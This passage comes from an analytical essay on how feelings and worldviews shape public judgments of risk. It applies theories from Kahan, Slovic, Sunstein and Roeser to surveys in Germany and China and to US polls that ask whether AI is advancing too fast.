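Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, traces risk perceptions to people's ideas of a good society. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, he takes this approach from Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, who proposed that people's beliefs about dangers reflect and reinforce their commitment to some ideal social order. Egalitarians, for example, object to commerce that produces inequalities of wealth and status, and tend to see industrial technologies as dangerous. Individualists value free markets and tend to dismiss the same dangers.

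In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan applies this to the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. People may hold whatever views of both best express their verdict on an activity. He adds that they may only report these views without holding them, in which case this account overlaps with the idea that "risky" means "bad".

On this account, the same news should affect people differently depending on their worldview. According to Kahan, egalitarians who hear about a school shooting think of the dead children and become more worried about private guns. Individualists think of the staff, whom the law barred from bringing guns to school, and become more worried about gun control. A theory in which frightening news makes everyone fear the same thing would not predict this difference.

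Kahan, Slovic and three colleagues tried to test the two theories against each other with an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a tiny scale. They reasoned that if feeling substitutes for missing information, it should matter less to people who know more. If it instead helps people work out what a technology means for their values, it should matter more to people who know more, since they need to know something about the technology to do that.

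About 80% of the participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet close to 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Their feelings strongly influenced these opinions. Compared with influences such as gender, race and ideology, feelings had a larger effect among people who already knew something about the subject. Feelings and worldview also explained more of the disagreement among participants who received information before giving their views than among those who didn't.

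This result is a problem for anyone who expects facts to displace feeling, but it may have a simpler explanation. People who have barely heard of nanotechnology have no settled feeling about it, so their answers about how they feel are partly noise, which weakens any correlation. Information may simply have given them something to have a feeling about. Slovic's version of the affect heuristic allows for this, because it holds that people consult the good or bad feelings attached to their mental images, and someone with no images of nanotechnology has no such feelings to consult. Kahan also says that the study is not conclusive.

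Unlike the four other explanations, the worldview account gives feeling a central role. Kahan thinks the evidence weighs decisively against the view that feelings are by-products of calculating costs and benefits. "Decisively" seems too strong, because the experiments of Finucane and colleagues reveal little about what participants felt. But Kahan disagrees with other researchers mainly about whether people who judge risks through their feelings are making a mistake.

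### Sunstein's case for experts

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong fear leads people into error because they attend to how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. Kahan, who disagrees with him, describes Sunstein's remedy as handing decisions about risk to trained experts whom politicians can't easily overrule. These experts would compare costs and benefits without letting the public's fears dictate the result.

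The best argument for letting experts overrule public fear appeals to what frightened people themselves want. Suppose a government can spend the same money to save 10 people from a hazard the public dreads or 100 from a dull one. Frightened people would favour spending it on the dreaded hazard. But most people mainly want to stay alive, and if they saw the figures they might well wish the government had saved the 100. On this view, the expert who overrules them serves their goals better than they do. Sunstein is pessimistic about persuading them with facts, because discussing an unlikely danger can make people more afraid even when the discussion is mostly reassuring. He suggests that changing the subject may be the best approach.

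However, experts have feelings too, and Roeser notes that enthusiasm for their own technologies, or concern for funding and prestige, can bias them. A more basic objection is that an expert who knows how many people a hazard will kill has no special knowledge of how much weight society should give to each kind of harm. In Kahan's example, some people object to leaving future generations with poisonous nuclear waste to manage. Including the probability that those generations will find a solution in the risk calculation does not answer that objection.

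Wolff similarly argues that quantified risk assessment can't by itself show current public safety practices to be irrational, because it gives too little weight to what causes a hazard. For instance, people may reasonably want to spend more to prevent deaths from a company's negligence than to prevent the same number of deaths from bad weather.

Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular perceptions as products of limited reasoning. Yet *Fear of Democracy*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, offers what may be the best defence of Sunstein. If disputes about risk are really about whose vision of society the law should endorse, they can be divisive and illiberal. Cost-benefit analysis may be valuable because it avoids these disputes, and people with very different values can all accept fewer deaths as a goal.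 This defence works less well for AI, because experts do not agree on a probability of catastrophe to use in the calculation.

### Slovic on feeling as guide and trap

Slovic thinks people need feeling. He relies partly on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with damage to part of the front of the brain. The patients kept their intelligence, memory and capacity for logic, but they lost the ability to attach feelings to the consequences of their actions and could no longer make sensible decisions about their own lives.

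Slovic's point about the bet with a 5-cent loss, that people give numbers little weight until they have a feeling about them, applies beyond bets. He describes an experiment in which Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a defect. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the smaller one, because they could judge the defect but not the number of entries. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. A poll respondent who reads that AI could prevent 200,000 deaths may similarly have no sense of whether that is a lot.

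Slovic and colleagues describe two ways in which feeling misleads people. First, others can manipulate it. Tobacco companies, for example, spend more than $10 billion a year on marketing in the United States, much of it on pleasant images with almost no information. Second, even without manipulation, people feel a large difference between no deaths and one death but hardly any between 500 and 600.

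Smoking shows why accurate numbers may not be enough. The economist Kip Viscusi asked more than 3,000 people how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was 43, while Viscusi put the true figure at 5 to 10. Since people overestimated the danger, he concluded that those who smoked had made an informed choice. Slovic and colleagues reply that beginners give little thought to risk and don't understand addiction until they are addicted. More than 85% of adult smokers said they would not start smoking if they could choose again.

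The weakness in Slovic's position is that it doesn't say which feelings to trust. Damasio's patients show that a complete loss of feeling is disastrous, but it doesn't follow that any particular feeling is accurate. Similarly, drivers need their eyesight, even though they sometimes see water on a dry road. Slovic's examples suggest, as a rough guide, being more suspicious of a feeling when somebody has paid to produce it. For AI, this would apply to both hopeful advertisements and alarming campaign videos.

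### Kahan on feeling as an expression of values

Kahan argues that emotions help people recognise which position fits their values. He draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who calls emotions "judgments of value". Grief, for example, is the appropriate response when someone we value has died, and a person who felt nothing would fail to grasp something about the loss. On this view, people would still need such feelings even if they had more time and better information.

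A survey result Kahan cites supports him well. Among participants who opposed more gun control, 87% agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. They accepted a large benefit for the sake of argument and still thought the downside too great, as Ruth does with AI, so their opposition did not depend on a low estimate of the benefits.

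But Kahan's theory also covers factual beliefs, where it is less persuasive. The claim that gun control would reduce crime is true or false regardless of what identity a person expresses by believing it. Kahan writes that people are motivated to reject information about risk when accepting it would threaten their commitments to a group. If someone lowers an estimate of AI's medical benefits for that reason, the estimate is distorted even though it expresses the person's values. It may also lead the person to act against those values. An egalitarian who wants poor people to have better medical care, but dismisses a useful technology because rich companies make it, could end up supporting a policy that leaves poor people worse off.

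Kahan accepts that protection from disease and catastrophe is a common interest, and that the law should use the best science to provide it. He proposes presenting information in a way that doesn't insult anyone's values. For example, he says proposals to use nuclear power against global warming made individualists more receptive to evidence about climate change, and egalitarians more receptive to evidence that nuclear power can be safe. This approach is more hopeful than changing the subject, although he admits that nobody knows whether it can succeed as a general programme.

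### Roeser on feeling as moral perception

Roeser makes a stronger claim than Kahan. She thinks emotions can reveal moral facts about a risk that a count of expected deaths leaves out, including whether the risk is fair, whether people have consented to it, and whether those who impose it have acted responsibly.

A hazard that kills 100 people every year has the same expected death toll as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million. Yet Roeser argues that a catastrophic risk can be morally worse than a chronic one with the same expected harm. A society can learn from traffic accidents and make its roads safer, but it may be unable to stop a nuclear meltdown once one has begun, and the damage may last for generations. People who dread the meltdown more may be responding to this difference. The argument applies even more strongly to human extinction, since nobody would be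 left to learn from the mistake.

Hayenhjelm (2020), in *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*, responds to a later book by Roeser. She finds the comparison between emotion and perception convincing when an observer can see everything that matters, as with a baby left outside in the baking sun. Decisions about risk are rarely like this. The harm hasn't happened, the victims may be unknown or unborn, and people react to someone's description of the situation. A respondent who reads a sentence about AI escaping human control and another who reads about a child with leukaemia may both have a fitting emotion, but each sees only part of the choice.

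Hayenhjelm also asks how anyone can tell when an emotion is mistaken. Roeser suggests correcting emotions with reason and with other emotions, especially compassion. But without an independent standard of right and wrong, it is hard to know whether compassion is the right correction. Compassion favours speed if we think of the people who will die waiting for a new drug, but delay if we think of the possible victims of a catastrophe.

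Even so, Roeser has a sensible view of what to do with public emotion. She describes a Dutch plan to store carbon dioxide underground at Barendrecht. Experts told residents that there was no risk and dismissed their concerns as irrational. Resistance forced the government to move the plan to the province of Groningen, where people also objected, and politicians gave up before any real debate. Roeser thinks it was a mistake to ignore the emotions and then a mistake to treat them as final. In her view, people should have discussed the concerns behind the emotions, which might have been sound or unsound. On this view, a poll showing that most people want slower AI development would be a reason to find out what worries them.

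### What a feeling is evidence of

Separating estimates from weights makes much of the dispute easier to settle. In *Ethical intuitions about risks*, Roeser agrees that intuitions are a bad guide to the size of a risk, and defends them only as a guide to whether it is morally acceptable. Sunstein's best examples are of frightened people who get quantities wrong, while Kahan's and Roeser's are of people who object to something the quantities leave out.

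Horror at human extinction can therefore be a good reason to give catastrophe a heavy weight. It may help someone appreciate what billions of deaths would mean in a way that the number alone does not. But the number of diseases that AI will cure depends on biology, clinical trials and how good the software becomes. A person's horror at extinction would be much the same whether AI was going to cure ten diseases or none, so it provides almost no evidence about which will happen. Someone who lets this horror both raise the weight they give catastrophe and lower their estimate of cures has counted the feeling twice.

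In an experiment by Hsee and Howard Kunreuther, which Slovic describes, people were willing to pay twice as much to insure an antique clock they loved during a move as to insure a similar clock they had no special feeling for, although the insurance would pay $100 in either case. Affection is a good reason to mind losing the clock, and perhaps to pay for a more careful carrier, but it doesn't make the clock more likely to break or the $100 worth more.

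Feelings can be evidence about facts when they come from relevant experience. Roeser cites a 2007 survey by Scheufele and colleagues in which scientists were more worried than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, and she attributes their worry to a better understanding of the subject. An engineer's unease about a system may likewise reflect faults that the engineer has noticed but can't yet describe, which would be a reason to look for them. The unease would still be weak evidence about the system's medical benefits, and most poll respondents have no comparable experience of AI.

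### Four tests for public opinion

Four tests can help to distinguish caution that expresses values from caution that comes from a distorted estimate, though none is conclusive.

Someone who accepts that AI may cure many diseases but still wants to delay it is keeping benefit and risk separate, as the opponents of gun control did. A negative correlation between ratings of benefit and risk is much weaker evidence that people fail to separate them, because it could also come from trust, loosely worded questions, or respondents giving their net judgment. Pollsters would learn more by asking about concrete quantities, or by stating the benefit and asking people to assume it is real.

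*Do answers respond to magnitudes?* People who care about lives should support a measure more strongly if it saves more of them. Slovic found that one group supported an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 lives more strongly than another group supported one that would save 150 lives. Even a measure that would save 85% of 150 lives got more support. "98%" sounds close to perfect, while 150 is hard to judge on its own. Nobody made this mistake when they saw the options side by side, so failing this test may show only that people had nothing to compare. Someone who consistently refuses any risk of extinction would also fail it.

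An answer is a poor guide to people's values if it changes when the question is reworded, or when they learn more or think for longer. Slovic and colleagues asked experienced clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. When an expert's assessment said that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. When it said that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. At least some of these decisions must have depended on the violent images that the first wording brought to mind. However, steady dread like Daniel's would also produce stable answers, and the nanotechnology experiment suggests that information can strengthen the influence of feeling.

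*Could some plausible set of values produce the answers?* Under the simple rule, a person who rates AI's benefit at 8 and its risk at 2 and favours delay must give risk more than four times the weight of benefit. That seems modest when the risk is human extinction. If the same person rated the risk at 0.1, the weight would have to be more than 80 times as large, and we could fairly ask whether they treat other threats to humanity the same way. Kahan discusses patients who fear catching HIV from an infected surgeon but calmly accept many larger risks of surgery. A consistent concern for their own health doesn't explain this, and he suggests that the fear expresses condemnation of people they associate with AIDS. Their choices do fit a set of values, but few of them would be willing to defend those values openly.

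## Surveys in which people rate AI's risks and benefits

The students in Finucane's study rated hazards such as pesticides and nuclear power. Researchers have since collected similar ratings of AI, from larger samples and in several countries. These surveys can show whether the people who see the most risk in AI also see the least benefit, as the affect heuristic predicts. They can't show that dread lowers people's estimates of AI's benefits, because the researchers didn't try to change anyone's feelings.

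### Seventy-one statements about AI

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people who broadly matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant rated 15 statements, randomly selected from 71, about what AI will do or be like in ten years, such as "creates many jobs" and "determines warfare". About 230 people rated each statement.

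For every statement, participants rated how likely it was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative if it happened, which the researchers used as its overall value. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they correlated so closely with the answers about personal risk (0.93). All the ratings used six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100.

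| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| decides on medical treatments | 30 | 46 | 6 | −15 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 18 | 49 | 5 | −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
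| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 13 | 35 | −5 | −20 |

Only 16 of the 71 statements had a positive average value, but participants distinguished between uses of AI. They considered AI useful for diagnosing illness but much less useful for deciding on treatment. They also rated driverless cars as slightly riskier than the average statement and far more useful.

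Participants answered quickly, finishing in a median of just under ten minutes. With five ratings for each of 15 statements, that leaves less than eight seconds per rating, and some of that time went to questions about age, education and personality. Finucane's students took about 5.5 seconds per item when they had no time limit. If people rely on feeling when they answer quickly, the effect is likely to appear in a survey like this.

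### What the 96.4% describes

Brauner and colleagues found that a simple formula predicts a statement's average value from its average risk and benefit:

**value = 1.4 − (0.504 × risk) + (0.710 × benefit)**

For driverless cars this gives 1.4 − 18.2 + 15.8 = −1, close to the actual 4. Across the 71 statements, the formula accounts for 96.4% of the variation in value. Brauner and colleagues also let the effect of risk vary with the benefit, but the extra term made no detectable difference. Expected likelihood was almost unrelated to value (a correlation of 0.05), which is reasonable because the question about value told people to suppose that the development had happened.

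The 96.4% describes averages of about 230 people, so it doesn't show that each person weighs AI's risks and benefits very consistently, even though the formula has the same form as the rule for Ruth and Daniel. Suppose the formula typically misses an individual's value rating by 40 points, in either direction. Averaging 230 people's ratings of the same statement cancels out most of these errors, so the formula typically misses the average by less than 3 points. It could therefore predict the average ratings of statements almost perfectly and still predict any one person's ratings poorly.

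The researchers also averaged each person's ratings over the 15 statements and compared people with one another. A formula of the same kind accounted for 82% of the variation in value. That figure is still high, but it too is based on averages, so it doesn't show how well the formula predicts one person's view of one use of AI.

### The inverse relation at two levels

Perceived risk and perceived benefit were negatively correlated both across statements (−0.52) and across people (−0.64). Among Finucane's unhurried students, by contrast, the correlation was much weaker across people (−0.12) than across hazards.

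The two correlations across people are not comparable, because Finucane and colleagues calculated theirs separately for each hazard. A general attitude to AI might influence each rating only slightly, and averaging 15 ratings would make that influence much easier to see.

For example, suppose risk and benefit correlate at −0.12 for any single statement, entirely because of people's general attitude to AI. Suppose also that everything else affecting the ratings is unrelated from one statement to the next. Averaging over 15 statements then strengthens the correlation to −(15 × 0.12) ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.12) = −0.67, slightly stronger than the −0.64 in the German survey. So people who dislike AI in general tend to rate it as both riskier and less useful, but that dislike may only slightly influence what they think of a particular use, such as AI in medical diagnosis.

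The random selection of statements probably also contributed a little. Someone who received many gloomy statements would have a higher average risk rating and a lower average benefit rating than someone with the same views who received cheerful ones.

The correlation across statements has a simpler problem, which is that several statements describe something bad by definition, such as AI dividing society or leading to loneliness. People can rate those as both risky and useless without using a mental shortcut. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of statements could have produced misleading relationships, but they don't think this explains the results, because they found similar patterns when they compared people.

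### Weighing, or one overall attitude

Brauner and colleagues call the inverse relation between perceived risks and benefits a cognitive bias, in which people play down the benefits of a technology they think is risky, but their survey can't establish this. The same correlation could arise if people answered with a net judgment of risks and benefits, or if they differed in their trust or in the evidence they had seen. The researchers also had no independent estimate of AI's benefits to compare with people's ratings.

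They also assume that people first judge risk and benefit and then arrive at an overall value. The affect heuristic reverses the order, so that an overall feeling comes first and influences both judgments. The formula would fit equally well either way. The survey's closest measure of feeling was the question of whether a development is positive or negative, but the researchers treated the answers as the outcome to explain.

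Their published correlations allow a rough check of whether one overall attitude, as measured by the value rating, is the only thing connecting risk with benefit. If it were, the correlation between risk and benefit should equal risk's correlation with value multiplied by benefit's correlation with value.

| | Risk with value | Benefit with value | Product | Risk with benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
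| Across people | −0.75 | 0.87 | −0.65 | −0.64 |
| Across statements | −0.80 | 0.90 | −0.72 | −0.52 |

Across people, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit is almost exactly what a single attitude toward AI would produce. Among participants who rated AI's overall value the same, those who saw more risk saw hardly any more benefit.

The averages for the statements look more like the result of weighing risks against benefits. Driverless cars and the statement that AI "raises our standard of living" had nearly the same value, 4 and 3. The cars had twice the perceived risk (36 against 18) but also a higher perceived benefit (22 against 17), as if the extra benefit had made up for some of the extra risk.

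This is some evidence, but not proof, that differences between people come largely from a general attitude to AI. Weighing risks against benefits could give the same result across people if something such as trust had already made their beliefs about the two move in opposite directions. A general attitude could also be a considered opinion about the technology or the companies that make it, rather than a feeling.

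A better test would measure people's feelings about AI separately, for example by asking what images AI brings to mind and how good or bad they find those images, before asking about its risks or benefits.

### What experts' ratings add

Many people suspect that the public's fear of AI comes from not understanding it. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues compared the German sample with 119 academics who work on AI, each of whom also rated 15 of the 71 statements. *AI & Society* published the comparison in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

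The experts saw less risk than the public (an average of 19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). Their average rating of value was still slightly negative, at −4. They disagreed sharply with the public about AI deciding on medical treatments. The experts rated its benefit at 55 and its risk at 13, while the public rated them at 6 and 46.

The researchers then fitted the same kind of formula to each group.

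| | Risk–benefit correlation | Weight on risk | Weight on benefit | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, across people | −0.64 | 0.361 | 0.703 | 82% |
| Experts, across people | −0.30 | 0.195 | 0.623 | 55% |
| Public, across statements | −0.52 | 0.504 | 0.710 | 96% |
| Experts, across statements | −0.53 | 0.483 | 0.795 | 92% |

Brauner and colleagues report that the public gives risk about half the weight of benefit, while experts give it a third. This holds for comparisons across people, but across statements the two groups are much closer, with the public giving risk 71% of the weight of benefit and experts giving it 61%. Experts and laypeople seem to treat risk in much the same way when they judge which uses of AI are better than others.

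These weights summarise differences between people or between statements, and it's possible that nobody in the survey holds them, so it would also be a mistake to read them as the values that separate Ruth from Daniel. They also depend on the scales, since a point of risk may not equal a point of benefit. Most of the statements concern everyday matters, and someone may care more about benefit than risk when AI recommends leisure activities but still think that almost nothing could make up for a catastrophe.

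The experts' ratings also show the inverse relation. Across statements, it is as strong as in the public's ratings, presumably in part because both groups correctly saw little benefit in things like criminal misuse. The correlation across people is a better test of whether knowledge matters, and it is less than half as strong among the experts (−0.30) as among the public (−0.64). The 95% confidence intervals (−0.45 to −0.12 and −0.67 to −0.60) don't overlap.

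Expertise may therefore help people judge risk and benefit separately. But the groups differed in other ways. The median age was 36.5 for the experts and 51 for the public, and 93 of the 119 experts were men. Academics who have chosen to work on AI may also vary less in their attitudes to it than the public does, and less variation tends to weaken a correlation.

"Lay error" is a poor name for the inverse relation, because AI experts appear to show it too, though perhaps less strongly. It may come from a bias that both groups share, or experts may have good reasons for rating riskier things as less useful, in which case some laypeople may have the same reasons. The rough check for a single overall attitude also gives a similar result for experts. The predicted correlation across people is −0.30 and the observed one is −0.295, though with only 119 experts, such a close match could be luck.

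### When risk and benefit come apart

Results from other European studies are mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 Italian study by Alessandro and colleagues in which people saw less social value in uses of AI that they thought posed more social risk. They also cite a 2023 German study in which Schwesig and colleagues found that people's willingness to use AI depended on how they saw its risks and opportunities, and that the balance between the two differed across medicine, transport and the media.

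*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a study of trust in AI in China, lists the work of Schwesig and colleagues among the studies in which people thought AI was both very useful and very risky. That may well be true, but even when both averages are high, the people who see more risk can be the ones who see less benefit. For example, if everyone rates AI between 5 and 9 out of 10 on both scales, those who give it a 9 for risk may give it a 5 for benefit.

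The Chinese study provides stronger evidence that people can judge AI's benefits and risks separately. Interviewers visited households in 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025 and obtained 10,294 valid responses. Participants agreed or disagreed with six statements about AI's benefits, such as convenience and efficiency, and eight about its risks, such as job losses and threats to privacy. They also said how acceptable they found 11 uses of AI, from household robots to virtual companions.

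The researchers distinguished four forms of trust in automated technology: a general readiness to rely on it (trusting stance), and the beliefs that it is competent, that it means well (benevolence), and that it keeps to accepted principles (integrity). In Siegrist's model, discussed in the previous section, trust raises perceived benefit and lowers perceived risk. In the regressions for China, only benevolence did both.

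| Form of trust | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting stance | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Competence | +0.13 | No clear relation |
| Benevolence | +0.03 | −0.20 |
| Integrity | +0.16 | No clear relation |

People with a more trusting stance saw slightly more benefit and more risk. *Beyond Risk Reduction* calls this "vigilant trust" and suggests that people who are open to a technology pay more attention to everything they hear about it, good and bad. People who saw more risk were also slightly more willing to accept AI (a correlation of 0.11), though perceived benefit correlated much more strongly with acceptance (0.49).

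This is hard to explain if a single good or bad feeling determines all the answers. In that case, someone who feels good about AI would see less risk and be more willing to accept it, so perceived risk and acceptance would be negatively correlated. The result looks more like version A of the earlier example, in which Cleo saw more risk and more benefit than Ana because she expected AI to be more powerful.

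Chinese participants who reported higher AI literacy saw both more benefit and more risk in AI. In the German survey, people who considered themselves better prepared to use AI saw more benefit but less risk. AI literacy may have different effects in the two countries, but the style of the questions may also explain the contrast.

The Chinese researchers asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. This tendency can hide an inverse relation between ratings of benefit and risk. For example, if two people's true ratings are 3 for benefit and 5 for risk, and two other people's are 5 and 3, the correlation across the four is −1. But one person in each pair might tend to agree, which adds a point to both ratings, and the other might tend to disagree, which subtracts a point from both. Their reported ratings would then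 be 4 and 6, 2 and 4, 6 and 4, and 4 and 2, and the correlation would be 0.

A habit of agreeing could therefore explain why people with a trusting stance reported more risk. It doesn't explain the benevolence result as easily, since people who agreed that automated technology means well reported less risk.

The sample is another reason for caution. The main analysis covers only 6,617 people because the researchers excluded the 36% who answered "do not know" to key questions. Many of those excluded probably knew little about AI. If Slovic is right that people use feeling as a shortcut when a subject is unfamiliar, those respondents may have been the most likely to show the inverse relation.

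### Danger as a reason for support

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) also measured risk and benefit separately. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study, 1,000 in each of nine countries including China, Germany and the United States. Participants rated four statements about AI's benefits to society and four about its risks. The researchers kept the two sets apart because people might think AI is both very beneficial and very risky, or neither.

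They used the ratings to predict support for six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Before collecting the data, they registered the prediction that people who saw more benefit in AI would be more supportive and people who saw more risk would be less so. Perceived benefit did predict more support, and was the strongest predictor, but people who saw more risk were also more supportive, contrary to the prediction.

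Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people regard military AI as a strategic necessity. If AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, they may not want their country to be without it. Such a person would rate AI's risk highly, perhaps with dread, and still favour building more of it. The simple rule for Ruth and Daniel can't represent this, because it always treats risk as a reason for delay and leaves out the danger of falling behind a rival.

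The result shows that people who rate AI's risks as high don't always want to hold it back. But it concerns military uses, and people may reason differently about AI in hospitals. It also doesn't rule out an inverse relation between risk and benefit ratings, since people could see military AI as necessary and still rate AI's benefits lower because they fear it.

Anyone who expects AI to be very capable has a reason to agree with some of the benefit statements and some of the risk statements. One benefit is that AI will help political parties communicate more successfully with voters, and one risk is that it will help them manipulate voters more successfully. Another benefit is that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats, and another risk is that unchecked AI development could pose such threats.

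### Ratings of catastrophe

These surveys have little to do with catastrophic risk. In China, the statements about risk covered jobs, privacy, biased algorithms and broader ethical problems. Jungherr and colleagues included existential threats as only one of four risks, so someone could get a fairly high score by worrying about unemployment and elections.

The German survey included the statements that AI "destroys humanity" and "can no longer be controlled by humans". Since each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, about 62% of participants would have seen neither. Those who rated either statement gave some strange answers.

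| In ten years, AI... | Public: risk | Public: benefit | Public: value | Experts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | 42 | −29 | −43 | −81 |
| independently writes news | 50 | −4 | −23 | −39 |
| creates valuable works of art | −11 | −38 | −16 | 3 |

On average, the public rated AI writing the news as a greater personal risk than AI destroying humanity. They may have rated extinction lower because it seemed unlikely within ten years. But if people generally account for likelihood when they rate risk, they should give higher risk ratings to statements they think more likely. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between perceived likelihood and perceived risk was only 0.15, too weak to distinguish from zero.

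Participants were told to suppose each development had come true when rating its value, so likelihood can't explain those ratings. If everyone had taken this instruction literally, the destruction of humanity would presumably have scored close to −100. The public rated it −43, better than criminal misuse, and also thought it less useless than AI making valuable art.

Some participants may have found the idea too absurd to answer seriously, and others may have clicked without much thought. The researchers had already removed people who failed an attention check or finished in less than a third of the median time, so any remaining carelessness must have been harder to detect. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* lists the risk scale from low to high, the benefit scale from useful to useless, and the value scale from positive to negative. If the scales appeared on screen in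 that order, a bored participant who clicked down one side would have rated everything as safe, useful and positive, or as risky, useless and negative. A few such participants would strengthen the inverse relation between risk and benefit ratings even if they had no feelings about AI.

At the end of the survey, Brauner and colleagues asked participants to choose the main priority for governing AI. Human control and supervision was the most popular answer, with 45%, followed by transparency with 13%. Concern about control therefore seems common, even if few people were thinking of extinction. But the researchers didn't tell participants what they might lose by keeping AI under human control, so the answers can't show how much of AI's benefit people would give up for it.

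## Polls that set safety against speed

Some pollsters in the United States have asked people whether they would accept slower progress, delayed breakthroughs or a Chinese lead in return for safety. The cautious answer was the most popular in all of these polls except one from 2024, in which people had to accept that caution might let China take the lead.

### Questions that name no cost

In a poll for *The Economist* in early May, YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 US citizens, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" In reply, 71% said it was too fast, 27% said it was right and 2% said it was too slow. Three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question, and 65% said AI was advancing too fast.

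Opinion may not have changed. The first question offered only those three answers, and they add up to 100%. In the second poll the same three add up to 88%, so about 12% of people presumably said they weren't sure. Among those who chose one of the three, 74% said "too quickly", slightly more than in the first poll.

Other pollsters have found similar majorities. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also let people say they weren't sure. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Fox News poll from January. Labow reports the most recent figures, from late-September interviews with 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC.

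| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, Fox News (RealClearPolling) | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| February, Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Early May, YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Late May, YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| September, AP-NORC (Labow) | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) point out in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by September even leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown. The share of respondents who said AI was developing "too fast" was still about the same as Pew had found in February.

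Hardly anyone thinks AI is moving too slowly, but respondents give up nothing by saying it is moving too fast. They may also have different concerns in mind, such as jobs for a truck driver or schools for a teacher. In the late May poll, YouGov also asked whether people agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed, so at least 43% of the sample said AI was advancing too quickly without accepting that claim. Some of them may still fear catastrophe, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should disagree that everyone *will* die.

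Lyons-Jones reports a similar mood in Australia, where 64% told the Lowy Institute, a think tank, that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points from 2024. Because respondents gave only a net judgment, the result doesn't show whether they expected little benefit from AI or gave heavy weight to its risks.

### Slower progress and delayed breakthroughs

Each option in the 2025 Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe had a drawback. The government could maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant reducing the rules. Of the respondents, 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure.

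This is one of the fairer questions, but its wording still slightly favors the cautious side. It contrasts "maintain", which suggests leaving things as they are, with the extreme position "as quickly as possible", and someone who wanted slightly lighter rules and slightly faster progress had no answer to choose. The question also combines AI safety with data security, which may matter more to many respondents. In the June–July survey in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security, the most negative result for any of the six areas it covered.

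The 80% to 9% split also overstates the disagreement, because most people on both sides wanted some rules. In the same Gallup survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, so at least two-thirds of those who put speed first must have agreed.

Of these polls, the 2025 Axios Harris poll comes closest to naming the benefits that slower development would postpone. In it, 77% of respondents wanted companies to develop AI slowly and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that led to mistakes.

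The phrase "get it right the first time" makes the slow option more attractive by assuming that going slowly works. Someone who expects slow companies to make the same mistakes a few years later can't answer honestly without rejecting that premise. But the wording also makes the fast option more attractive, because "mistakes along the way" sounds like something companies can fix, and a person who would accept mistakes might not accept a chance of human extinction. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

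The two answers add up to 100%, so anyone who was indifferent is also counted on one side or the other. Suppose 50% of people firmly prefer slow development, 15% firmly prefer fast development and 35% don't care. If three-quarters of the indifferent people pick the option that sounds nicer, the poll will show 76% for slow and 24% for fast. That almost exactly matches the published result, even though only half of these people firmly prefer slow development. Gallup's 11% unsure suggests that indifference is less common than in this example, but it could still account for a good part of the 77%.

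"Breakthroughs" is vague too. It could mean a cancer drug or a better phone, and the delay could last six months or thirty years. Each respondent has to guess the size of the benefit and the length of the delay, and affect could distort those guesses. If dread has made Daniel think that AI's breakthroughs will be minor, he will be happy to wait for them.

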